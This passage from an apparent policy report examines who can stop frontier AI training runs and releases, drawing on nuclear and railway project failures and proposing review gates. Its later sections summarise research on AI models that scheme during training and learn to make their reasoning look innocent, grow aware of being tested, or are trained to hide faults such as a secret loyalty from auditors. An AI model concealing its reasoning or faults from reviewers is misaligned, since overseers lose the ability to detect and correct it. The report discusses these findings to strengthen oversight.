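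By December the practice seemed to have gone further. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the agency sometimes slows unreleased models and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several". He names no models and cites no source for this. If the report is accurate, some companies have in effect needed permission.

### The case for secrecy and discretion

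The White House did not answer Semafor's questions about why it was keeping the framework private. It may have had good reasons. Publishing the tests would let companies train their models to pass them, and would show rival governments which abilities worry American officials most. VandeHei reports a related fear among intelligence officials that China might steal AI companies' work on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The companies had told the NSA that this work was progressing unexpectedly fast.

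Discretion also lets officials respond to events nobody anticipated when writing the rules. Anthropic released Fable 5 only a week after Trump signed the order, and Congress could not have passed a law in the 19 days it took to impose the restrictions, improve the safeguards and lift the restrictions. A rigid standard might have kept the model off the market longer.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that reviews before release are reasonable and that some technical details should stay classified. But she notes that export-control rules have long included public thresholds, such as encryption key length, while the government's assessment methods stayed secret. Her point is a good one, because an attacker learns nothing useful from knowing how long a review can last or where a company can appeal.

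Secrecy also makes it impossible to tell whether the reviews work. A US Senate *CAISI Letter* (2026) cited reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test results. De Mooy proposes publishing annual figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. Outsiders could then at least see whether the reviewers ever block a model.

### What boards, states and the EU can block

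A company's board can stop a release or a training run because it controls the budget and can replace the chief executive, but the company may not have to ask the board before going ahead. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors, can delay a launch. Under commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, the committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. This is the clearest blocking power inside any frontier company, but the wording covers releases, not training runs.

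Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the company's board. The trust can therefore choose directors who would stop a dangerous model, but it cannot veto individual models itself. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decisions about risky training and deployment. Managers can halt training, as OpenAI's did in August 2026, but both companies leave that decision mainly to people who are responsible for the company's commercial success.

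California's SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, but it doesn't let the state block a model. A company could be fined for breaking a promise not to start a run without certain protections. But the maximum fine for one violation is less than half a percent of the $225 million run in the earlier example, and the company could rewrite its framework before starting the run.

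New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated the ban's removal before signing.

The European Commission has more power. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can require the company to reduce it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code also promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This promise does cover training, but the company itself makes the judgment.

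| Who decides | Can they stop a release? | Can they stop a run from starting? |
|---|---|---|
| Company board | Yes | Yes, but usually nobody has to ask |
| OpenAI's safety committee | Yes | Only by persuading the board |
| US government under Order 14409 | No | No |
| US government under export controls | It did so in June 2026 | Untested |
| California and New York | No | No |
| European Commission | Yes, within the EU | No |

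None of these governments legally requires a company to get permission before it starts training. California came closest with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Under the bill, before starting training, companies would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to fully shut the model down, but not an official's approval.

Export controls might restrict training indirectly. The June directive covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so a similar order about an unfinished model could prevent many of the company's researchers from working on that model. VandeHei reports that the government also asked AI companies to pause their work on breaking encryption, though it is unclear whether all of them did. That request concerned a line of research, but it came well before any release.

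### What a decision rule has to settle

A formal power to stop a run needs rules for its use. De Mooy would limit reviewers to five outcomes: go, go with conditions, release to a limited group, a fixed-length delay to gather more evidence, or a restriction under a named legal power. A closed list like this prevents officials from holding up a company over vague "concerns" without telling it what would satisfy them.

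The rule then needs a time limit. Order 14409 allows up to 30 days, but it doesn't specify when the 30 days start or what happens if officials want longer. A company could also use up the time by handing over evidence slowly. Norway's late review avoids this by pausing until the ministry has supplied adequate documents. A review of an AI model could do the same, as long as reviewers had to list everything they needed at the start.

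What happens when a review's deadline passes matters even more. In American merger reviews, companies normally have to wait 30 days, or longer if officials ask for more information, and may then merge unless the government goes to court. A new medicine, by contrast, stays off the market until the regulator approves it, even if the regulator misses its target date.

AI companies disagree about which approach to copy. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) analyses a June proposal by OpenAI that would require evaluations before release. Under the proposal, the evaluator could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the evaluator missed the deadline. Anthropic proposed a system like aircraft certification, in which the government could block or reverse a release. In its statement about the June shutdown, the company repeated that governments should have this power,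 as part of a fair and transparent process set out in law.

Khan points out that OpenAI's version weakens if the evaluator is short of staff. Suppose companies finish 20 frontier models a year and the reviewers have time for 15. If models go ahead by default, as in OpenAI's version, five reach the public each year without a complete review. If models wait by default, the queue grows by five a year, and after two years the reviewers are eight months behind. Waiting by default would give companies a strong reason to lobby for more reviewers, whereas under OpenAI's version they would benefit from a shortage.

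De Mooy prefers release by default. Officials who wanted to hold a model back for longer would have to cite a legal power and state their grounds. A better rule would depend on how reversible the decision is. Pretraining can reasonably start by default, since a reviewer can still stop the run at a checkpoint. Publishing a model's weights should need explicit approval, because nobody can recall them. First internal use should also need approval, but the check on the test environment is short, so this needn't take more than a few days.

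Written reasons make a stop more useful as well as fairer. Anthropic had to work out which technique had alarmed the government before it could fix the problem. If some of the evidence is secret, officials can give the full reasons to company staff with security clearances and publish a short version.

An appeal has to be quick, since a model may be out of date within months. It should go to someone who did not make the original decision, and the stop should stay in force until the appeal is decided, or every company would appeal in order to release. Most proposals let only the company appeal, which slightly biases the system towards approval because nobody can challenge a mistaken "go". Letting a dissenting reviewer appeal against a "go" would help correct this.

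Officials need a separate power for emergencies, because they can't wait for a 30-day review when a model is already helping people attack hospitals. The best safeguard on that power is probably a short expiry date. If officials could act immediately but had to give written reasons within 14 days, the June directive would have lapsed on 26 June unless the government had justified it. The Center for American Progress would add judicial review and perhaps a power for Congress to override the restriction.

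### The risks of a veto

The most serious worry is political misuse. The Center for American Progress imagines that officials could give only one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election, or hold back one company's model while letting a competitor in which the president has invested go ahead. Anthropic was already fighting the Defense Department in court when the export controls arrived, so some people suspected that the government was singling it out. There is no public proof of this, but if the process is secret, the government cannot show that it treated the company fairly.

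The government restricted Anthropic's models without a formal veto, so refusing to create one doesn't remove this danger. A formal veto would at least come with published grounds that a court could review. But it would give a hostile official a clearer and more permanent power, and courts usually defer to the government on national security. An independent agency whose leaders serve fixed terms, like ASN, would be safer than an office that answers directly to the president, though American presidents have been weakening such protections.

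A veto could also entrench large firms. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that more than 25 organisations asked the White House to publish its framework, partly because officials had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the briefings. Khan compares compulsory evaluations to a tollbooth at the point where a start-up becomes a frontier company. A review that cost a company $5 million would equal 10 percent of a $50 million budget but only 0.05 percent of the roughly $10 billion Anthropic spent on computing in one quarter.

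The usual proposals for easing the cost of review for small developers are to exempt them and to have the government or an industry levy pay for reviews. Both would help, but an exemption should depend on what a model can do as well as on the size of the company. The White House framework leaves out open models altogether, which spares many small developers but also exempts the one kind of release that nobody can reverse. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that a voluntary scheme can miss dangerous models because their developers decline to take part.

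Delay is the easiest cost to estimate. OpenAI complained that limited access keeps the best tools from users, including the people who defend computer systems. Suppose reviews delay 20 frontier models a year by 30 days each, and each delay costs $200 million in lost income and public benefits. The total is $4 billion a year, so the reviews would have to prevent one $100 billion disaster every 25 years to pay for themselves. Reviewers can avoid much of this delay by working while the company runs its own tests. If that cut the delay to ten days, preventing one such disaster every 75 years would be enough.

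## Holding a decision under commercial pressure

Someone who can stop a project may still be unwilling to do so. At the V.C. Summer nuclear plant in South Carolina, managers paid for an outside assessment and hid the bad news it contained. Britain's HS2 railway had a public review and a published dissent, and the government still approved construction before the design was ready.

### The V.C. Summer assessment

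In 2008 two utilities agreed to build two new reactors at V.C. Summer for about $9.8 billion. SCANA, a private company, took 55 percent through its subsidiary SCE&G, and state-owned Santee Cooper took the rest. SCANA's share of the cost was larger than its stock-market value at the time. South Carolina law let the company charge customers for financing costs during construction if the state's Public Service Commission approved.

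The most detailed account of what followed is the SEC's *Complaint* (2020), which accused SCANA, SCE&G and two executives of fraud. The companies settled, so not every allegation was tested in court, but both executives pleaded guilty in a related criminal case.

In April 2015 SCANA's nuclear team wrote that Westinghouse, the lead contractor, had "no credibility for developing a realistic schedule". Two days later Stephen Byrne, the executive in charge of nuclear operations, gave financial analysts Westinghouse's dates. The reactors had to be running by the end of 2020 to qualify for up to $1.4 billion in federal tax credits. According to the SEC, senior managers knew the project was not viable without the credits.

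That August the owners hired the engineering company Bechtel for $1 million to assess the project. Bechtel's *V.C. Summer Nuclear Generating Station Units 2 & 3 Project Assessment Report* (2016) describes 35 interviews, 353 documents and restrictions on Bechtel's access. Bechtel could read most documents only as a single paper copy in a room at the site, and it never saw the commercial terms of the main contract. Its task was to help complete the project as cheaply as possible, so nobody asked it whether the owners should stop.

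Bechtel presented its findings to SCANA's executives on 22 October. Five days later, SCANA announced an amended contract with very different dates.

| | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original contract | April 2016 | January 2019 |
| Westinghouse's 2015 schedule | June 2019 | June 2020 |
| Bechtel's estimate | December 2020 to August 2021 | June 2022 to June 2023 |
| Amended contract | August 2019 | August 2020 |

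Bechtel's dates were a best case, because they assumed the owners would follow its recommendations and construction would speed up considerably. Bechtel also found that the owners had no team that could check the progress Westinghouse reported.

### How the findings disappeared

In November, Bechtel sent a draft report to the owners' lawyers, who had formally hired the firm. According to the SEC, SCANA's outside lawyer told Bechtel to hold the final version, then asked it to remove the completion dates and much of the criticism of management. Bechtel agreed to put its conclusions about the schedule in a separate document. A week after the draft arrived, Byrne and the chief executive, Kevin Marsh, told the commission that the reactors were on course to qualify for the tax credits.

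Utility Dive compared the two versions. The draft mentioned that Bechtel had assessed the schedule, while the final report, dated February 2016, stated that "a specific assessment of the project schedule is not included".

The final report still listed eight significant problems, including designs that often could not be built as issued, and urged the contractors to produce a more achievable schedule. But without Bechtel's dates, readers could not see how far SCANA's public promises were from its own consultant's estimate.

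Few people had a chance to read even this version. In March 2016 the state's Office of Regulatory Staff asked SCANA whether it had hired any consultants for the project. SCANA named two, whom it had paid $5,000 and $25,000, and left out Bechtel.

The amended schedule required the contractors to complete 3 percent of the project each month, but they averaged 0.5 percent in the first four months of 2016. SCANA was spending over $1 billion a year on its 55 percent share, which suggests the two owners together spent more than $3 billion between Bechtel's presentation and the end of the project.

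The owners were also receiving false information. The Justice Department alleged that a Westinghouse executive, Jeffrey Benjamin, assured them from September 2016 to March 2017 that the reactors would be finished on time. The owners paid Westinghouse more than $600 million in that period.

Westinghouse then went bankrupt, and on 31 July 2017 the owners abandoned both reactors. They had spent about $9 billion and the reactors were less than half built. Officials at Santee Cooper thought the total cost could exceed $25 billion, according to Utility Dive. On 4 September, South Carolina's governor released Bechtel's report, by then 19 months old, over the objections of Santee Cooper's lawyers, according to World Nuclear News' *US governor releases report on VC Summer flaws*.

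The Justice Department's *Fourth and Final V.C. Summer Executive Sentenced for Misconduct* lists the convictions. Marsh received two years in prison and Byrne 15 months, both for conspiracy to commit mail and wire fraud. Benjamin received a year and a day for causing SCANA to keep false records. Westinghouse's project director, Carl Churchman, served six months of home detention for lying to investigators. Prosecutors said SCANA's executives had withheld information in late 2016 to keep the project going.

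Stopping in 2015 may not have been the right decision. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia kept building two reactors of the same design and finished them in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original cost. But South Carolina's regulators approved higher bills, and investors bought SCANA's bonds, without information the executives already had.

### HS2's decision to proceed

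HS2 is a high-speed railway that the British government originally planned to run from London to Leeds and Manchester. In 2019 Boris Johnson, the new prime minister, ordered a quick review of "whether and how to proceed", in the words of the Department for Transport's *Oakervee Review*. The government wanted an answer before issuing the Notice to Proceed, which would start main construction on the first phase, from London to the West Midlands.

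The reviewer, Doug Oakervee, was a former chairman of HS2 Ltd, the state-owned company in charge of the railway. He supported going ahead. The latest estimate for all phases, £80.7 billion to £87.7 billion, came from the "Chairman's Stocktake" by HS2 Ltd's chairman at the time. Railnews' *Long-awaited Oakervee HS2 review is published* (2020) reports that Oakervee saw a "considerable risk" that the stocktake's prices for the first phase would not hold.

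In a dissenting report published weeks before the decision, Oakervee's deputy, Lord Berkeley, put the cost at no less than £107.92 billion and argued that Parliament had been "seriously misled", according to The Independent's *HS2*. The Construction Index's *Berkeley publishes his dissenting report on HS2 failings* reports that the review panel disbanded before the drafting was complete, and that its members saw the final draft but could not change it. This may be less serious than it sounds, since Oakervee wrote that every other member supported the report's approach, according to Modern Railways' *Oakervee favours building full line*.

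Johnson approved the railway on 11 February 2020, the day the review came out. At the time, the department expected the first phase to cost £35 billion to £45 billion, according to a letter from its top official, Kelly (2020).

In *Major Transport Projects Governance and Assurance Review*, Stewart (2025) found that changing political aims had pushed HS2 forward before its design was mature enough. Officials awarded the second stage of the main construction contracts to protect the schedule, and overruns on those contracts became by far the largest cause of rising costs. Interviewees' reasons for the hurry included political pressure, a belief that delay would raise costs, and fear that the government would cancel the project. The pandemic, the war in Ukraine and high inflation also made things worse.

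Stewart notes that external experts and several government departments had examined the HS2 contracts before HS2 Ltd signed them, and calls the result a collective failure. The UK government's *Review of implications for the Civil Service and wider public sector* (2026) found that people inside the system saw HS2 Ltd's board as "cheerleaders" for high-speed rail. One board member complained that the data the board received obscured bad news. Ministers and civil servants relied on the same data.

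The government cancelled the northern sections in 2023. The 2026 review shows the estimate for the remaining railway rising 84 percent, from £44.6 billion in 2020 to £82.2 billion, apparently in 2019 prices. The first phase alone may therefore cost about as much as the Chairman's Stocktake estimated for the whole network. Civil Service World's *HS2 reset* reports that trains will not run before 2036, ten years later than first planned.

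### Why sponsors carry on

Psychologists call this pattern escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more into a failing project because of what has already gone into it. In 1985 Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked students to imagine running an aircraft company that had spent $9 million of a $10 million budget on a plane that radar could not detect. A rival had just started selling a better one. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last $1 million on finishing the plane. In another group, only 10 of 60 would have spent $1 million on the same plane when nothing had already been invested.

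Arkes and Blumer also ran a field experiment at a university theatre, where they gave discounts to randomly chosen buyers of season tickets. People who had paid full price saw about 4.1 plays in the first half of the season, against 3.3 for those with discounts, but the difference faded in the second half. In 2007, Daniel Friedman and colleagues found even weaker evidence, with only small and inconsistent effects when people played a computer game for real money.

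Personal responsibility seems to make escalation worse. In a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw, business students divided research money between two parts of a company. Some had chosen one part for an earlier investment and then learned that it had done badly. They gave it about $13 million of the next $20 million, while students in the other groups gave less than $10 million on average. Staw and two co-authors later followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and found that the banks recognised more bad loans after senior managers left. New managers also like to blame their predecessors for losses, so this doesn't prove that the old ones were clinging to their decisions.

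V.C. Summer fits these findings well. The executives' bonuses depended partly on the project, and Byrne told the court that the reactors were supposed to be "the crowning achievement of my life", SCETV reported. SCANA had also repeated its completion dates to investors and regulators for years, so correcting them would have raised the question of how long it had known they were wrong. Because the owners controlled Bechtel's report, they could avoid making the correction. In Norway, a project passes to a new decision-maker at each gate, from ministry to Cabinet to parliament, but at V.C. Summer the people who had made the promises also decided what to disclose.

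Continuing is sometimes rational because a half-finished project needs less money to complete than a new one, as noted earlier for training runs. But it is a mistake to count what has already been spent, or avoiding the embarrassment of stopping, as part of the value of finishing.

### The same pressures at AI companies

AI companies have promised launch dates before finishing their tests. The *Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the main safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week, and that staff received invitations to a launch party before the tests were complete. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch was stressful for staff but denied cutting corners. Some outside testers also had only days with its models in 2025, down from months for GPT-4. However, OpenAI paused work on a model in August 2026, and Anthropic paused new releases that November.

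Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, contained the clearest promise to stop. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if its models would reach the next level of danger before it could put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. The first was that the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not strong evidence that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finished, more capable models were available. The second reason was that governments had moved slowly and had come to favour competitiveness over safety. The third was that one company might not be able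 to achieve some of the safeguards needed for later models. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

The company could have nominally kept its promise by defining the later safeguards so loosely that it would always meet them. It rejected this option because doing so would have defeated the policy's purpose. It has replaced the old commitment with published safety goals, which it describes as non-binding, and regular risk reports.

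Competition clearly played a part. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *TIME* unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider such promises worthless. Unlike SCANA, Anthropic was at least open about the change. But a promise gives the public little protection in difficult cases if the company can withdraw it as those cases approach.

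OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 is harder to interpret. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out".

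Korbak says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping it possible to monitor AI systems. The researchers' letter says Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

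Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages and the policies. The researchers might have broken a reasonable rule, or the company might have used a rule to remove inconvenient people. Either way, colleagues who talk to outside evaluators now have reason to be more careful, as the researchers' letter warned.

The need to raise money adds another pressure. SCANA's false statements helped it sell $1 billion in bonds, according to the SEC, and Marsh told regulators that the company could not wait for better market conditions. An AI company with large computing bills may be in a similar position. Suppose it plans to sell $50 billion of shares, and news of a delayed model would cut the price by 4 percent. It would raise $2 billion less, ten times the $200 million cost of delay assumed in the earlier stopping rule. But most of that $2 billion is a transfer from existing shareholders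 to new ones, who pay less for the same shares. A reviewer acting for the public should leave that transfer out of the cost of delay, though the company's managers will count it.

A share sale also forces a company to disclose more. Securities law punishes misleading statements to investors, and SCANA's executives were punished for making them. Anthropic had to tell investors that it had crossed its own threshold for automated research.

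### The case against pausing alone

The best argument for going ahead is that if one careful developer pauses while others move forward, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. Anthropic made this argument in its February policy, adding that the developer that paused would lose some of its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The policy also said that this situation had "not yet arisen".

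Whether the argument works depends on how far a pause would set a company back against its rivals. Suppose a careful company and a careless rival are equally likely to be the first to build a dangerous system, and only the first system built affects the risk. The careful company's version has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster and the rival's has a 3 percent chance, so the overall risk is 2 percent. A pause to add safeguards would halve the risk from the careful company's version but make the rival more likely to be first.

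| Rival's chance of being first after the pause | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 55% | 1.9% |
| 60% | 2.0% |
| 70% | 2.25% |

The pause reduces the overall risk only if it raises the rival's chance of coming first by less than ten percentage points. A delay of a few weeks might well stay below that limit, but a year's delay probably would not. But if both systems are dangerous regardless of which comes first, the pause always helps, because the rival's risk exists with or without it.

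Another weakness of the argument, which the numbers don't measure, is that any company can use it, and each is likely to think itself more careful than the others. If three companies all believe they are the most careful, at least two are wrong. A company that relies on the argument should have to show evidence about its rivals' safeguards as well as its own. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this. When a comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report, in addition to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

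A company's restraint can also influence its rivals. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. If so, Anthropic's decision to weaken the policy may influence them too.

Competition is a good reason not to promise an open-ended pause regardless of what rivals do, but a poor reason to refuse a delay of two or three weeks for a specific test. OpenAI gave up about two weeks of reinforcement learning in August 2026 and remained one of the leading developers.

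### Releasing money and computing in instalments

A sponsor funded in stages has to make its case again at each stage. In 2025 the British government reduced the amount HS2 Ltd could spend on its own authority until ministers regained confidence in the company, according to the Department for Transport.

V.C. Summer had a similar arrangement, in that SCANA needed the commission's approval for new schedules and higher bills. The approvals did little good because the commission relied on the executives' testimony. Whoever releases the next instalment has to see the evidence directly.

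Funding a project in instalments can also harm it. Stewart criticised HS2's dependence on annual funding and recommended a long-term settlement, because a railway builder can't plan well if its money might run out each year. Instalments are less of a problem for a training run, which lasts months and can resume from a saved copy.

If reviewers approved a $225 million run in the $22.5 million steps suggested earlier, the company's computing system could require an outsider's signature before releasing each step. The signature would provide the most protection in the early steps. By the last step, the company would be choosing whether to spend $22.5 million to finish a $225 million model, which is almost exactly the choice that most of the students in Arkes and Blumer's study got wrong.

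### Stop conditions written in advance

In a 1992 experiment, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw tested several ways of reducing escalation. People put less money into a failing product if they had first set a minimum result it had to achieve. They also put in less if they were told they would be judged on how they made the decision instead of how it turned out.

The owners of V.C. Summer could have agreed to reconsider the project if monthly progress stayed below half the required 3 percent for four months. That condition would have been met by the end of April 2016, 15 months before they abandoned the project. But someone would have had to keep the measure of progress consistent. SCANA's nuclear team complained that the contractor kept changing its metrics and resetting its baselines, which made performance impossible to measure.

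Anthropic's old commitment was also a written stop condition, and its history suggests two improvements. First, stop conditions should depend on facts that are easy to check, such as "stop if monitoring has been off for more than a day" or "stop if the hacking tests are not finished by the second checkpoint." People could argue for months about whether a condition like "stop if the model is dangerous" has been met. Second, a company should be free to change its conditions for future runs, but should change them for a run already under way only if someone with no stake in that run agrees.

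Strict conditions will sometimes stop a harmless run. That is a reason to make the first consequence a short halt and a new decision, ideally by someone who did not approve the run.

### Reports the sponsor cannot edit

Bechtel's contract made its findings the owners' property, and the owners marked the report as confidential legal advice. For training runs, the unedited copy suggested earlier should reach the regulator on the same day the company's board receives the report. If the company sees a draft first to correct factual errors, the reviewer should record every change the company requests. SCANA's lawyer would have found it much harder to ask for the completion dates to be removed if the commission could have read the request.

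In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic asks outside reviewers of its risk reports to publish their comments within 30 days. Reviewers may criticise the company's conduct but can't reveal confidential information. These are good terms, but the full process is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, or when the trust requests it. The comments may also arrive after the company has made its decision.

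Publication doesn't guarantee that anyone will act. Lord Berkeley's dissent was public before the government approved HS2, and it didn't change the decision. But it put a higher cost estimate on record, so ministers could not later claim that nobody had warned them.

### Protection for people who object

SCANA's staff knew a great deal, but when one member of the nuclear team objected, she did so to Marsh, who had the most to lose from her objection. According to Marsh's own notes, she told him in January 2016 that she wanted no part in the company's filings to the SEC because its disclosures scared her.

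Under its policy, Anthropic lets staff report possible violations anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one board member must receive it. The company also says its agreements with staff won't prevent them from raising safety concerns in public. But the company investigates these reports itself, so a complaint about its most senior managers still depends on the board's independence.

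California's SB 53 adds legal protection for certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to managers inside the company. It doesn't list private evaluators such as METR among the protected recipients, so it may not help someone in Korbak's position. A company could avoid much of this uncertainty by agreeing in writing, before an evaluation begins, what its staff may share with the evaluator. An outside arbitrator could then judge any dismissal connected with the evaluation. Companies need to protect secrets, and a researcher who leaked a model's weights should not escape punishment by calling the leak a safety concern.

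### Gates shared among rivals

If all the leading companies had to pass the same gate, none would fall behind the others by stopping there. A shared gate would answer the competitive argument more directly than any of the other measures, but US antitrust law makes it difficult for companies to arrange one by themselves.

The Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay new models could look like an agreement to restrict supply. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 a society of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument, saying that Congress should decide whether competition in a market is too dangerous.

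Antitrust authorities have good reasons to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. In 1969 the Justice Department sued America's largest carmakers for allegedly agreeing to hold back pollution controls. The companies settled without a trial. A pact between AI companies could likewise become an agreement to avoid expensive safeguards or keep out a smaller competitor.

Companies still have some lawful options. They can share test methods and information about attacks, which carries much less legal risk than agreeing on release dates. They can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a proposed plan. Each can also announce independently what it would do if others met the same standard, as Anthropic has done, though such announcements become risky if they resemble negotiation.

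Government involvement would greatly reduce the legal risk of a shared gate. The Defense Production Act lets federal officials sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate pandemic supplies. A law requiring every developer above a certain level of ability to pass the same review would be simpler, because the companies would not need to reach an agreement. Anthropic's policy says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue for their systems' safety and whether their arguments are adequate.

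Even a compulsory American gate would not bind companies elsewhere, and Chinese developers are only some months behind. If the reviews were short, a shared gate could use up only part of the American lead. Each company would also need some assurance that the others had stopped, such as inspectors' access to records of their chip use.

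## A worked review of a hypothetical run

The example below takes one training run through all five gates. The company, the run and the reviewers are invented, as are all figures about them, including deadlines and estimates. Figures about real companies and experiments appear with the name of their source.

The company estimates that the run will cost $1 billion and take seven months. Using the ten past overruns from the earlier forecasting example, the reviewers put P50 at $1.25 billion and P80 at $1.6 billion. The board approves $1.25 billion and keeps the $350 million difference between P50 and P80 in reserve. The company also forecasts that the model will score 60 on a test of hacking skill, and agrees to add safeguards if it scores 70 or higher.

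### Documents, questions and deadlines

Team A follows the run from start to finish. Team B sees it only at the end.

| Gate | Documents | Main question | Reviewers | Time limit (invented) | Possible outcomes | If time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing contract | Spending plan; supplier contracts | Could the company still pay its bills if a later gate held a model back for six months? | Two finance specialists | 10 days | Go; smaller contract; delay | Go |
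| Start of pretraining | Forecasts of cost and ability; security plan; stop conditions | Are the forecasts honest and the protections ready? | Team A (four people) | 20 days | Go for the first $100 million; conditions; delay; stop | Go |
| Each checkpoint | Test scores beside the forecasts; state of the safeguards | Is the model still the one the company planned? | Team A | 5 days, while training continues | Go; conditions; 14-day delay; stop | Go |
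| First internal use | List of network connections and permissions; tests of the monitoring | What could the model reach, and who would notice? | Team A and an outside security specialist | 5 days | Go; fewer tools; delay; stop | Wait |
| External release | Safety case; log of internal incidents | Do the safeguards work against people trying to defeat them? | Teams A and B, separately | 30 days, alongside the company's own tests | Go; limited release; delay; stop | Wait |

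Each time limit starts when the reviewers have all the documents, but five days is still short. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside review of the Hugging Face break-in in which two planned days at OpenAI's offices became six. The reviewers had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to analyse, and the AI systems they used cost roughly $400,000 to run. Team A could meet a five-day limit only if it already had access to the company's systems and knew its staff.

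The checkpoint reviews also produce evidence that may no longer exist at release. Charnock and colleagues note that a model may scheme visibly in the middle of training and later learn to make its written reasoning look innocent. During one stage of training for OpenAI's o3, the rate at which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2 percent to over 20 percent. Team A should therefore keep its results from every checkpoint and compare them.

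In late 2026 Anthropic accepted delays at three of these gates. It moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company also limited its own staff's use of a frontier model and held back new releases until its misuse filters improved. These were real sacrifices, but pretraining will wait longer only if Anthropic is "not satisfied" with its progress by January, and nobody outside the company can check that condition.

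### What a pass or a flag means

A run is unacceptable if fully informed reviewers would refuse to let it continue as planned. A flag is the reviewers' finding that a run is unacceptable, and it may be wrong. Suppose that 5 percent of runs like this one are unacceptable, and that reviewers catch 70 percent of those and wrongly flag 10 percent of the rest. Out of 1,000 runs, the results would be:

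| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Acceptable | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

The reviewers flag 13 percent of runs, but only 27 percent of the flagged runs (35 of 130) are unacceptable, because acceptable runs outnumber unacceptable ones by 19 to one. If every flag led to a stop, the review would stop 95 acceptable runs. Of the runs that pass, 1.7 percent (15 of 870) are unacceptable.

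To apply the stopping rule to these percentages, suppose an unacceptable run has a 10 percent chance of causing the $100 billion harm used earlier, and an acceptable run has none. Before review, an average run has a 0.5 percent chance of causing that harm, slightly above the 0.4 percent at which a run should stop. The chance falls to 0.17 percent after a pass and rises to 2.7 percent after a flag. A flagged run should therefore wait, even though it is probably acceptable.

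The false stops are also worth their cost on these figures. If each of the 130 flags leads to a $200 million delay that prevents half the expected harm, the delays cost $26 million and prevent $175 million of harm per reviewed run.

A 70 percent catch rate may be too hopeful. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden faults, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator could question each model and then make ten guesses about its fault. It succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 58 percent with the best extra tool. The investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so a stronger one might do better, but allowing ten guesses made success easier. Every model had a fault, so the experiment doesn't measure false alarms.

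Human reviewers also miss many errors. *Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment in which researchers added nine major errors to medical papers and sent them to reviewers for the *BMJ*. The reviewers found about three on average. Nearly a quarter found one or none, according to *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*. Those reviewers were busy volunteers, so a paid team with weeks to work should do better.

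If the review caught 58 percent of unacceptable runs, 2.4 percent of the runs it passed would be unacceptable. If it caught only 35.5 percent, that share would rise to 3.6 percent, and a pass would lower the chance of harm only from 0.5 to 0.36 percent.

### Adding a second reviewer

A second reviewer helps only by noticing things the first one missed. The table below assumes that each reviewer alone has the same 70 and 10 percent rates.

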